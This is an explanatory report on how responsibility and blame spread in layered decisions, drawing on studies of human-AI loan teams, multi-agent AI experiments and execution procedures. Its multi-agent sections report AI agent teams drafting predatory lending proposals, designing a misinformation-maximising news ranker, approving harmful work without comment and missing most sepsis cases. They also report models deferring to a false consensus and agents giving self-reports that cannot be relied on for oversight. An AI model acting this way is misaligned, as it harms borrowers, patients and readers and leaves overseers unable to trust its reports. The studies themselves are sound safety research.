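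MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) describes scenarios in which a person made a racially biased decision about a court case, a job, a university place or medical care. Participants held the person less responsible when an AI system had contributed to the decision. The reduction was about as large as with a human adviser, even though participants expected algorithms to be less accurate in such matters.

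*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested, with real money, whether advice reduces punishment for selfish choices. Deciders could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by either a person or GPT-4. Then 633 evaluators, a representative sample of Americans, learned what each decider had done and what kind of advice they had received, without reading the advice itself. Evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point took 3 points from the decider.

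| Advice to a decider who chose selfishly | Points spent on punishment: human adviser | Points spent on punishment: AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| To be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Evaluators spent 5.41 points punishing selfish deciders who had received no advice. Selfish advice reduced punishment by about a fifth, and advice to be generous increased it. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made no detectable difference. The sample was large enough to detect a one-point gap quite reliably, so any real difference is probably small.

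The evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale where 0 placed all of it on the decider and 100 placed all of it on the adviser. When a decider had followed selfish advice, the rating was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI adviser. Evaluators thought a person who followed an AI was very slightly more responsible, but didn't punish that person more. Leib and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and they offer several explanations. The difference may have been too small for evaluators to pay for extra punishment. The scale also made evaluators weigh the adviser against the decider, but they could punish only the decider.

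Evaluators penalized deciders slightly more for being generous against human advice to be selfish than for being generous without any advice (they spent 2.24 points compared with 1.92). If this applies to lending, an approver who overrules the AI agent and lends to someone who then defaults may be blamed more than one who makes the same loan on the agent's recommendation, which would give approvers a reason to sign whatever the agent drafts.

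### AI teammates in a loan office

In the experiments closest to the loan pipeline, participants assigned a larger share of responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI system than to one whose teammate was another human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,801 people in all. Participants read about a team that processed loan applications, made up of one human and either an AI system or a second human. In the scenario, an internal investigation found the team responsible for a mistake but did not establish which member had caused it.

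In one study, the team checked loan amounts against identity documents and payslips, much as the invented bank's agent and approver do. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two members, with 100 meaning all of it belonged to the human the study focused on. That human was the participant, an "Employee 1" or someone called Jo.

| Study | Participants | Mistake | Human judged | Responsibility with AI partner | Responsibility with human partner |
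|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 | 602 in total | Falsified finances, leading to oversized loans | Employee 1 | About 65 | 51.4 |
| 2 | As above | Wrong file numbers | Employee 1 | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans that borrowers could not repay | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 601 in total | Discriminatory lending | Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |
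| 4 | As above | Discriminatory lending | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The gap ranges from 7 to about 14 points, and it appeared for both serious and trivial mistakes. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the gap to perceived autonomy. People think an AI system works within limits others have set, so they assume the human had more freedom to question or override the result. In Study 2, participants rated the human as having more of the team's autonomy when the partner was an AI (about 70 out of 100, against 53 with a human partner).

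These ratings statistically account for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point gap, leaving more than half of it unexplained. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, and some may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. Two other explanations had less support. People did not feel that an AI partner threatened their self-worth more than a human one. They thought the AI had less of a mind, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility.

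The slider divides a fixed total of responsibility, so lowering one colleague's share raises the other's. Two human colleagues with identical roles should each get roughly 50, whatever the participant thinks of the mistake. If one colleague is an AI system and participants find it odd to hold an AI responsible, the human's share must rise above 50, even if they blame the human no more than they would alongside another human. The studies therefore show that people assign less responsibility to an AI than to a human colleague, but not that they blame the human more severely.

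Participants in Study 1 placed slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues say the effect is strong enough to counteract people's habit of protecting themselves, but Study 4 suggests that the two coexist. Participants gave themselves 8 points less responsibility than they gave Jo when the partner was an AI, and 10 points less when the partner was a human.

In these scenarios, the slider also had no option for blaming anyone else, though a bank employee might blame the vendor, the technology team or the manager who set the hourly target. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they studied stated opinions about imagined cases in a single industry. They also did not publish their analysis plans beforehand (preregistration), but a fluke is unlikely because the result repeated across four samples.

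### When the AI chooses the harmful act

A loan officer and an AI that check documents together have similar tasks, but blame may fall differently when one party sets a goal and the other decides how to reach it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. Participants in Britain and the United States rated how much each party had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. They rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not require blaming another less.

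| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

People blamed whoever chose the crime, even though the AI always carried it out. They did not distinguish further between an AI that chose only the method and one that also chose the goal.

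Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, with an AI giving the instructions and a person doing the hacking. A person who hacked on an AI's explicit instructions received a blame rating of 87, while an AI that hacked on a person's explicit instructions received 47. The human received more blame in all four comparisons between a human and an AI in the same role. This agrees with Nyilasy and colleagues' finding, and because Carro and Lagnado used separate scales, the shared slider cannot fully explain Nyilasy and colleagues' result. The AI received more blame than the user only when the AI had chosen to commit the crime and the user had not.

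Another of the studies resembles a layered pipeline more closely. Its story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing as before. The language model received 70 and the tool 79. When the user had ordered the hacking, describing the AI as two components produced no such drop in blame for the user.

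This result is the most direct sign in these experiments that adding software components to an account of a harm can shift blame away from people. It needs replication because Carro and Lagnado compared a new group of participants with those from an earlier study instead of randomly assigning people to the two descriptions.

Adding the developer to the story also lowered participants' ratings of the user but barely changed their ratings of the AI. In one version, the developer had discovered in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer much the same in both, which suggests that choosing not to know did little to help the developer. But the user's request also differed between the versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deliberate ignorance.

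### Why the results differ

The studies of machines seem to disagree about whether AI protects people from blame. They also compare different things.

| Study | The machine's part | Punishment or opinion | Comparison | Result for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | Delegate | Punishment | Human delegate | Less punishment |
| MIT IDE | Adviser | Opinion | No adviser | Less responsibility |
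| MIT IDE | Adviser | Opinion | Human adviser | About the same |
| Leib and colleagues | Adviser urging selfishness | Punishment with real money | No adviser | Less punishment |
| Leib and colleagues | Adviser | Punishment with real money | Human adviser | No difference |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Teammate | Opinion | Human teammate | More responsibility |
| Carro and Lagnado | Actor under a user's instructions | Opinion | The AI itself | More blame if the user chose the crime, less if the AI did |

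The choice of comparison explains much of the disagreement. Nyilasy and colleagues never asked about an employee who worked alone, who would presumably have received all 100 points with nobody to share them. By that measure, an AI teammate reduced the human's share by 35 to 52 points, and a human teammate reduced it by 45 to 59. So an AI partner may well reduce a person's responsibility, as the studies of advice found, but by less than another person would. If an employer replaces one of two loan officers with software, the remaining officer could get more of the blame, even though adding the same software would reduce the blame on an officer who had always worked alone.

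Blame also depends on the machine's role. An adviser leaves the final choice with a person, and in Leib and colleagues' experiment that person kept most of the responsibility whoever gave the advice. An AI that chooses a criminal method on its own is more like Bartling and Fischbacher's free delegate, and people blame it accordingly. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants didn't know what the AI had done, so they had to rely on assumptions about how much freedom such systems have. Those assumptions may change as people get used to agents that work for hours without supervision. If they do, and if perceived autonomy drives the effect, the effect should shrink.

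Whether people judge themselves or others affects how much responsibility they assign, but it doesn't explain the disagreement. Nyilasy and colleagues cite Dong and Bocian (2024) as evidence that people judge themselves and others differently when AI is involved. But in their own Study 4, the gap between AI and human partners was about 10 points for participants judging themselves and 9 for those judging Jo.

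The results may depend on whether participants have to spend real money to act on their judgments. In Leib and colleagues' study, evaluators judged human and AI advisers slightly differently but did not pay to act on that difference. The gaps in the loan studies are several times larger, but nobody has tested whether people would pay to punish the human member of a human-AI team more. Testing this would require an experiment that compared a person working alone, a person with a colleague and a person with an AI, with a separate scale for each party and a real cost for punishing.

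In the invented loan case, most of these findings suggest that people would blame the approver. The approver made the final choice, could have rejected the agent's draft, and worked with a partner that people consider less autonomous. This makes the approver a likely moral crumple zone. The manager who allowed three minutes per file resembles player A, who could have secured a better result but left the choice to someone else.

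Bartling and Fischbacher's recipients knew exactly what A could have done, and they still took 1.31 points from an A who had delegated. But an applicant who receives a denial letter doesn't know that the hourly target exists, so the manager may not receive even that much punishment.

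## Experiments on teams of AI agents

A layered pipeline can fail to serve its purpose even when all its members are software. Suppose the bank replaces its AI agent with a team in which separate agents read the identity documents, record the income, work out the debt ratio and draft the decision. The income agent records the applicant's fortnightly income of $2,000 as monthly income. The ratio agent correctly divides $1,300 by $2,000, and the drafting agent correctly reports that 65% is above the bank's ceiling. Any of them could have opened the pay stub, but the bank asked none of them to check whether the applicant could afford the loan.

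*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a weakness of agent teams in general terms. The coordinating agent has authority over the result but sees little of the other agents' reasoning, while those agents control their own steps but lack the wider context.

### One agent compared with an organisation

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same twelve tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Two tasks involved building software. The other ten involved writing consulting proposals, and each of these tasks was based on conduct for which a US federal agency had taken action against a company.

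In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% in 18 months. It mentioned that its most profitable customers were often lower-income households and minority communities who refinanced their loans or paid late fees. A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target these customers and proposed products that would improve their finances. A team running the same model proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes, selling them loans with an 18-month refinancing cycle, and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators. Shen and colleagues report on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

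Teams running Opus 4.1 also averaged higher business scores and lower ethics scores than single agents across the twelve tasks. Single agents refused to write a proposal more often, and each refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but 78% of the ethics gap remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them also found the teams' work less ethical (0.38 against 0.72).

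The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics at all. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In a software team, one agent devised a news-ranking method that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the request without comment. From reading the transcripts, Shen and colleagues suggest that each agent assumed ethics was someone else's job, but they did not measure how often this happened.

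Results from a newer model, Opus 4.5, gave some hope that better training would solve the problem. The ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and almost disappeared in one software task, but it stayed the same in the other.

### A sepsis classifier with two goals

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), whose group overlaps with the earlier one, measured what the agents did in the two software tasks and tried to close the gap. They compared a single coding agent with a team of nine, all running the same model. The team's project manager divided the job into eight modules and gave one to each of the eight coders, who shared a folder but could not message one another.

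One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. According to the instructions, a missed case would be fatal. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

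No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient, but the budget covered treatment for only 14 people. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how far to sacrifice one for the other.

The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases the program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, teams scored about 59 points lower than single agents, or roughly 17 more missed cases out of 28. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. With two less capable models, it was only about 5 points (Opus 4.1) and 1 point (Sonnet 4.6).

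A high safety score doesn't prove good work, since a program that treats everybody catches every case, at $4,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues take the single agent's compromise between safety and cost as the right one, and a hospital might disagree. But the Mythos Preview team's result is hard to defend even as a way of saving money. One of the changes described below raised its score by 84 points, so the original team caught at most 16% of cases. Within the budget, a perfect program could have caught half of them, and treating 14 patients at random would have caught about 14%.

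### Testing, discovering harm and fixing it

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, meaning that agents who would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team. They define the term by behaviour, unlike Naumov and Tao, who define it formally. They looked for three steps: testing the finished program on real data, noticing that it missed too many cases, and trying to fix it. Another AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had taken each step, quoting the passage that showed it.

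Teams of Mythos Preview agents tested the whole program less often than single agents, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they discovered. This happened even though a team got credit for a step if any one of its nine agents took it. These teams were less likely to act than a single agent, whereas the larger groups in the seizure experiment were about as likely as one person to produce a helper.

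Srinivasan and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much these steps mattered. They calculated the average gap between single agents and teams across all five models, then recalculated it while statistically holding constant whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix. If the steps explain the gap, it should shrink.

| Held constant | Remaining gap in safety score |
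|---|---|
| Nothing except the model | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and discovering harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, discovering harm and attempting a fix | 3.9 points |

The three steps therefore account for 84% of the gap. This is strong evidence that they matter, but it does not prove that they caused 84% of the harm. The experimenters decided which runs used a team, but not which runs included a test or a fix. The agents in some runs may have been more careful throughout, which would produce both more fixes and better programs. Most of the 84% also comes from attempted fixes, the step closest to the final score. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced its judgement despite the rule about quotations.

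### Reviewers, safety leads and written specifications

Srinivasan and colleagues tested three forms of code review as a remedy: separate reviewers for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and review by the project manager. They repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap.

Making everyone responsible did not reliably work either. In one version, the instructions told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, whoever had caused it. In another, coders had to report safety concerns to the project manager. The first result makes it less likely that narrow instructions explain the whole gap. A coder with one module to write has little reason to test the other seven, but in this version all eight coders had the wider duty as well.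 This makes it more plausible that each left the job to the others.

Results were better when the project manager appointed one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. A safety specification that the project manager wrote before dividing the work helped less consistently. The table shows how many points each arrangement gained over the original team.

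| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with written specification | Team with safety lead | Team with lead and specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +54.2 | +53.5 | +78.9 | +84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +15.9 | +15.8 | +23.1 | +29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | −2.8 | +7.3 | +37.6 | +36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +5.3 | +15.9 | +19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | +6.3 | +10.5 | −0.6 | +10.9 |

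Srinivasan and colleagues concluded that teams reliably returned to the range of single-agent scores only when they had both the lead and the specification. That range allowed for chance variation and included single agents whose instructions had two extra sentences about safety, so mentioning safety does not by itself explain the improvement. With Opus 4.7, a team with both still scored about 7 points below a single agent with ordinary instructions.

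The lead and the specification seem to work differently. Testing, discovery and attempted fixes account for 76% of the lead's average benefit but only 6% of the specification's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification made the coders more cautious within their own modules, without making anyone more likely to check the whole.

For the bank's team of agents, the closest equivalent would be one agent that compares the finished decision with the original documents and can correct any figure in it. A second agent that only reviewed the ratio calculation would find nothing wrong. The safety lead also had time to run the program, and a rule naming one human owner would not guarantee that the owner had enough time.

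### News articles and consulting proposals

The second software task gave weaker support to this explanation. The agents had to build a program that picked 50 news articles from a pool of 90, half of which was misinformation. The safety goal was to keep misinformation to at most 5% of the list, and the business goal was to reach at least five million views. A full list could not meet either goal, because only 45 articles were genuine and the 50 most popular articles had about 4.3 million views in total.

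Teams again produced less safe programs. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's team performance on one task is therefore a poor guide to its team performance on another. The lead and specification together were again the most reliable remedy, though an 8-point gap remained with Opus 4.6. The lead alone gained only 1.5 points on average.

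Testing, discovery and attempted fixes accounted for 16% of the gap in this task, and that share was not statistically significant. An agent discovered the harm in about 7% of the original teams' runs, compared with 27% in the sepsis task, and no Mythos Preview team discovered it. Something else must explain most of the gap. In the earlier experiment with Opus 4.1, Shen and colleagues found that single agents usually added explicit filters for misinformation, such as rules against sensational headlines, while teams almost always relied on a language model's predictions alone. Dividing the work may therefore have changed the design before testing began.

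Srinivasan and colleagues also repeated the ten consulting tasks with teams of eleven or twelve agents. They found a clear ethics gap with Opus 4.1, some gap with Opus 4.7, and smaller gaps with the other models. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's score above the single agent's, and adding a written specification as well raised it further. Another Claude model scored the runs, but only those that produced a proposal. In one set of 150 single-agent runs, up to 124 had no score for this or other reasons, so some comparisons left out most of the cases in which an agent might have refused.

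All of these teams ran on Anthropic's models. In the earlier work, Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and agents running GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, tested models from six companies and found that delegating harmful tasks to a second agent made some systems more likely to carry them out and others less likely. A bank would have to test its own team on its own task. The safety documents that AI companies publish with their models would be little help, since Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, found that as of August 2026 they contained almost no evaluations of groups of agents.

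### Models that believe others have already agreed

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested whether a model reasons less independently when told about other agents. In 22,500 trials, a model had to find an identification code by following a chain of three facts through many irrelevant log entries. The prompt also included a wrong code as a preliminary guess.

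Some prompts contained no mention of other agents. Others contained a statement that one named AI model would check the answer and correct any errors. The rest contained a statement that two, three or five such auditors had already agreed on the wrong code. The auditors did not exist, and the model being tested saw only the statement about them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the source of the unrelated text surrounding each problem.

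| Model | Surrounding text | No auditor | One auditor | Two auditors, agreed on the wrong code | Five auditors, agreed on the wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Research questions | 100 | 96 | 43 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 | Software issues | 100 | 97 | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4 | Conversations | 98 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Research questions | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software issues | 100 | 100 | 83 | 95 |
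| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Conversations | 87 | 83 | 59 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Research questions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Software issues | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Conversations | 52 | 51 | 50 | 51 |

Despite the title, most of this is not a bystander effect. The prompt with one auditor is the closest to the seizure experiment, because the model knows that somebody else could catch a mistake but not what they think. It changed accuracy by 4 points at most in eight of the nine comparisons. The large falls came when the auditors had supposedly agreed on a wrong answer, which is a test of conformity. Shehata and Li themselves conclude that the presence of others is not the mechanism and that the expected consensus is. Accuracy also rose in most cases as the number of auditors went from two to five, whereas a bystander effect should grow with the size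 of the group. (The mix of auditors changed too, so this comparison is not a clean one.)

Deferring to a consensus can also be reasonable. A model told that five capable systems agree has some evidence, even if it is false, whereas the existence of four other listeners gave the students no evidence about whether the victim needed help.

GPT-5.4's result with one auditor and conversational text is the exception. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 25%, although it adopted the wrong code in only 7% of trials. In most of the other trials, it neither gave the correct answer nor endorsed the wrong one, which resembles leaving the work to the auditor. But this happened in one of nine comparisons, and nobody has yet explained why.

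Claude Sonnet 4.6 took part in both sets of experiments. It was not swayed by any number of imaginary auditors, but its teams still scored about 14 points lower than a single agent on the news task. An agent that resists a false consensus evidently won't necessarily check work outside its own module. The bank would need to test for both failures, for example by giving the drafting agent a wrong income figure with and without a note that two other agents had confirmed it.

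### Behaviour without felt responsibility

None of these experiments tests whether agents feel responsible. Srinivasan and colleagues recorded whether agents tested, fixed or passed on a problem, and an agent can do any of these whether or not it experiences anything. They explain the behaviour by noting that developers train agents to follow their instructions closely, and that an agent that goes beyond its assigned task can do damage. Staying inside one module is usually right, but it leaves a gap when no agent's task includes the whole. A coder that never runs the finished program also doesn't know that the program misses sepsis cases. A person in that position might feel fully responsible for their own module and still miss the harm.

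In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired 800 agents in a game that 764 people had already played. Each partner chose how much risk to take for a larger reward, and the game averaged the two choices. Each partner then divided the credit or blame for the result between the two of them. Like the people, the agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, though the difference was smaller. Asking agents who was responsible for a decision would therefore not settle the question.

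The people who gave more weight to their partner's interests when choosing also showed less of this bias. Among the agents, that link disappeared once Okada and colleagues controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. They tested only one model, Llama 3.3, but they warn against relying on such self-reports for oversight. If the bank's drafting agent accepts full responsibility for a summary, the bank still has to check the log to see whether the agent opened the pay stub.

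## Institutions that split decisions to spread or hide responsibility

In 1446 the city council of Frankfurt decided to pay its executioner a regular salary instead of a fee for each execution, "so that the council is not guilty of his activities". Dubber (1996), in *The Pain of Punishment*, treats this as an early case of officials distancing themselves from a punishment they still controlled. The council was unusual in recording its reason. Most institutions that split a decision leave evidence only of the procedure, so researchers have to infer the motive from how the procedure works and whom it protects.

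### Blank rounds and dummy buttons

Some firing squads include a rifle loaded with a blank. For an execution planned for September 2025, the Utah Department of Corrections (2025) announced a squad of five officers, four with live rounds and one with a blank. None of them would know who had the blank. *How Utah's execution by firing squad works* (Pflaum, 2017) reports from the state's manual that the squad's leader loads the rifles where the shooters can't see.

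The familiar explanation for the blank is that each officer can believe he fired it. This is probably right, but official support is hard to find. The 2025 announcement gives no reason for the blank. UC Davis School of Law's *The Executioner’s Conscience* infers from the same procedure that Utah felt more ambivalent about the method than one might expect.

Shooters may also be able to tell whether they fired the blank. A rifle recoils much less when it fires a blank, because no bullet leaves the barrel. According to Pflaum, Utah's officers must pass an accuracy test with the same rifles they will use at the execution, so they know how a live round feels. The manual also mentions "wax bullets", which give a more realistic recoil than blanks. Utah reportedly used one when it executed Ronnie Lee Gardner in 2010.

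Even if the blank perfectly imitated a live round, each of the five officers would still have an 80% chance of having fired a live one. The blank also doesn't change an officer's degree of blame on Chockler and Halpern's scale. Suppose any one bullet would kill. With five live rounds, each officer has a degree of responsibility of 1/5. With four, each officer who fired a live round has a degree of responsibility of 1/4, but nobody knows who fired the blank, so each of the five has a degree of blame of 4/5 × 1/4, or 1/5. Any comfort must come from being able to imagine being completely innocent. South Carolina doesn't use a blank, and all three volunteers who shot Brad Sigmon in March 2025 had live rounds.

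Missouri bought a lethal-injection machine that created a similar doubt electronically. The machine's manual, *Death by Lethal Injection* (Leuchter, 1988), describes two executioners pressing switches at the same moment. A circuit picks one switch at random to control the machine and does not store the choice, so nobody can find out later whose switch worked. If the electronics fail, each executioner pulls one of a pair of knobs. Only one knob in each pair is connected, and whoever prepares the machine knows which one.

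The manual gives no reason for this design either, but it is hard to think of another. The spare battery power and backup syringes make the machine more reliable, while the random circuit does nothing to deliver the drugs. Leuchter's company also said it "assumes no liability for the intended or actual use of this device", much as the vendor's licence does in the loan example. Leuchter had no formal engineering qualifications and became notorious for denying the Holocaust. The manual is good evidence of what he sold to Missouri, but weaker evidence that the machine worked as described.

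Japan executes prisoners by hanging. In August 2010 its Justice Ministry let journalists see the gallows at the Tokyo Detention House. They reported that three officers each press a button at the same time, without knowing which button opens the trapdoor. Accounts of other Japanese gallows mention as many as five buttons. The ministry publishes little about its procedures, so these details depend heavily on reporters and former staff.

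These devices resemble the two-person rule for US missile crews, under which two officers must turn separate keys at the same time to launch a missile. Either officer can prevent the launch by refusing, whereas an executioner who refuses to pull one of Leuchter's knobs prevents the injection only if that knob is the connected one. Under Naumov and Tao's knowledge requirement, both officers are responsible for a launch because each knew that refusing would stop it. By the same requirement, neither executioner is responsible for the injection, because neither knew whether refusing would make a difference.

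A bank that adds a second approver could be spreading responsibility or hiding it. If both approvers must agree to a denial, the applicant has an extra chance of someone opening the pay stub. If the bank sends the denial however the second approver votes, it has only given the first approver someone to share the blame with.

### A chain of necessary steps

Dubber describes American capital punishment as a sequence of tasks given to different people, ending with the person who presses the button. Each task is necessary for an execution, but none is sufficient. Every participant therefore has a choice, since stopping any step would stop the execution, but each can also say that their own step killed nobody.

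Dubber argues that participants shift responsibility through time as well as between people. Those who impose a death sentence tend to treat the execution as the morally important event, while those who carry it out tend to see the sentence that way. Bandura gives examples of both in *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*. Jurors expect appeal judges to make the real decision, and a guard on an execution team said that approving or refusing was "for the judges and juries". In the loan pipeline, the vendor can likewise call its score only advice, and the approver can say the score had already settled the matter.

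Dubber also thinks the wish to disperse responsibility helps explain the long delay between sentence and execution. Delay does let jurors and judges think of the death as somebody else's future problem. But appeals also take time because courts sometimes find errors in trials. An appeal can both relieve a judge's conscience and save an innocent prisoner, so its effect on the judge doesn't show why it exists.

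### What execution work does to staff

Michael Osofsky began interviewing prison guards in Louisiana as a teenager in the 1990s. By the time he graduated from Stanford in 2003, he had completed 246 interviews, according to La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*. Staff also rated their agreement with 19 statements, such as that murderers have forfeited the right to live and that present methods of execution minimise suffering.

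Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005), in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, used this material to compare three groups of staff at prisons in three Southern states. Execution teams carried out the sentence, support teams comforted the condemned prisoner and the victims' families, and a third group of guards had no part in executions. The statements covered eight mechanisms of moral disengagement.

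The execution teams disengaged most. They offered the strongest moral, economic and social justifications, were the most likely to disclaim personal responsibility, and dehumanised prisoners most. Support teams rejected disengagement, and uninvolved guards rejected it less firmly. A person's role seems to matter more than their proximity to the execution, since support teams work much closer to executions than uninvolved guards do. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Stanford Psychologists Study Impact of Executions on Prison Staff* (2025) summarises the results as disengagement rising the closer staff are to the execution, which doesn't quite fit the difference between those two groups.

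The comparison can't establish that the work changed anyone. People who already thought condemned prisoners deserved to die may have been more willing to join an execution team. Psychiatric News' *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers* reports that most of the 50 death-row staff in an earlier round of Osofsky's interviews worked there by choice. Bandura adds that support staff became more disengaged as they took part in more executions. This suggests that experience has an effect, although those who couldn't bear the work may have left. Oklahoma would make a useful comparison because it assigns execution duty and bars employees from volunteering, as Death Penalty Information Center's *Law Review Article Considers the Human Cost of Execution Work* notes.

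Staff also may not have answered freely. La Nación reports that Burl Cain, the Louisiana warden who gave the order for lethal injections, helped with the research. A guard who had doubts about an execution might have hesitated to share them in a project his boss supported.

No one compared a divided execution with an undivided one, either. Bandura describes a strap-down team whose members each secure one part of the body, such as the left leg or the head, and argues that this builds a low sense of responsibility into the system. It may, but Osofsky and his colleagues compared execution teams with staff who did different jobs. To isolate the effect of splitting the task, they would have needed a team in which one guard did all the strapping.

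If these arrangements are meant to protect staff, they succeed only in part. *It's Not Gonna Leave Any Scars*, an analysis of three earlier publications, found that execution officers had varying difficulty justifying their actions and spreading responsibility for them. One member of an execution team told Osofsky's group that the first execution had disturbed him but the next few had not, adding "It affected me that it didn't affect me." A bank's approver could hardly react this way to a wrong denial, because the approver usually doesn't know that it is wrong.

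### Plausible deniability

In an execution, the state publishes its order but hides who carried it out, whereas in a covert operation it tries to hide the order itself. National Security Council directive 10/2, issued in June 1948, defined US covert operations as those planned so that, if they were exposed, the government "can plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them". The original aim was to protect the United States and its agents from the consequences of exposure abroad.

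In 1975 a US Senate committee under Frank Church reported on CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro of Cuba. It concluded that officials had extended the doctrine of plausible denial to conceal the decisions of presidents and their senior staff. The doctrine was originally meant to let the government deny covert operations to the world, but by the time of the Castro plots it was also used to let a president deny them to Congress.

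Several habits made this possible. Senior officials expressed a wish without specifying the means, and CIA officers replied in phrases such as "removal" and "the magic button". They seldom put such orders on paper. An assassination manual in the CIA's training files for the 1954 coup in Guatemala advised against ever recording an instruction to kill. In its plots against Castro, the agency also recruited organised-crime figures, who had their own reasons to want him dead. Richard Helms, a former CIA director, told the committee that nobody wanted to embarrass a president by discussing murder in front of him.

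Each layer let the people above it truthfully deny things, but also left the people below room to misunderstand. If a president said that Castro had to go, a subordinate might hear an order to kill him, and the president could not forbid a plan that nobody had named. This favoured the leader, who could accept a success and disown a failure, while the subordinate risked guessing wrong.

The committee found that the government had lost control of its own operations as a result. John McCone became director of the CIA in November 1961 but did not learn of the agency's dealings with organised crime until August 1963. In May 1962, CIA officials told the attorney general, Robert Kennedy, about an earlier plot and led him to believe it was over, although another officer had revived it a few weeks before. After months of testimony, the committee could not establish whether any president had authorised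 the killing of Castro, but it held that presidents were ultimately responsible for their subordinates.

Congress tried to make presidents answerable for covert operations in advance. The Hughes–Ryan Act of 1974 barred the CIA from spending money on a covert operation until the president found that it was important to national security. Reagan administration officials got around this too when they sent rebels in Nicaragua some of the proceeds from secret arms sales to Iran. The national security adviser, John Poindexter, testified that he deliberately didn't ask the president about the transfer so that he could "provide some future deniability for the President if it ever leaked out". He also testified that he tore up a signed finding on the arms sales because it would have been embarrassing.

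Poindexter's testimony is unusually direct evidence of deliberate deniability. It also shows that a person can be protected this way without asking for it or even knowing about it. Similarly, a bank's technology team might keep an alarming test result from the manager out of loyalty. The manager could then honestly deny knowing that the agent misread fortnightly pay, and an investigator who looked only for instructions from the manager would find none.

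### Blame avoidance

Elected politicians have the same incentive in less secret matters. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that they often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. A policy that takes $100 each from a thousand people and gives it to a thousand others could therefore lose votes overall.

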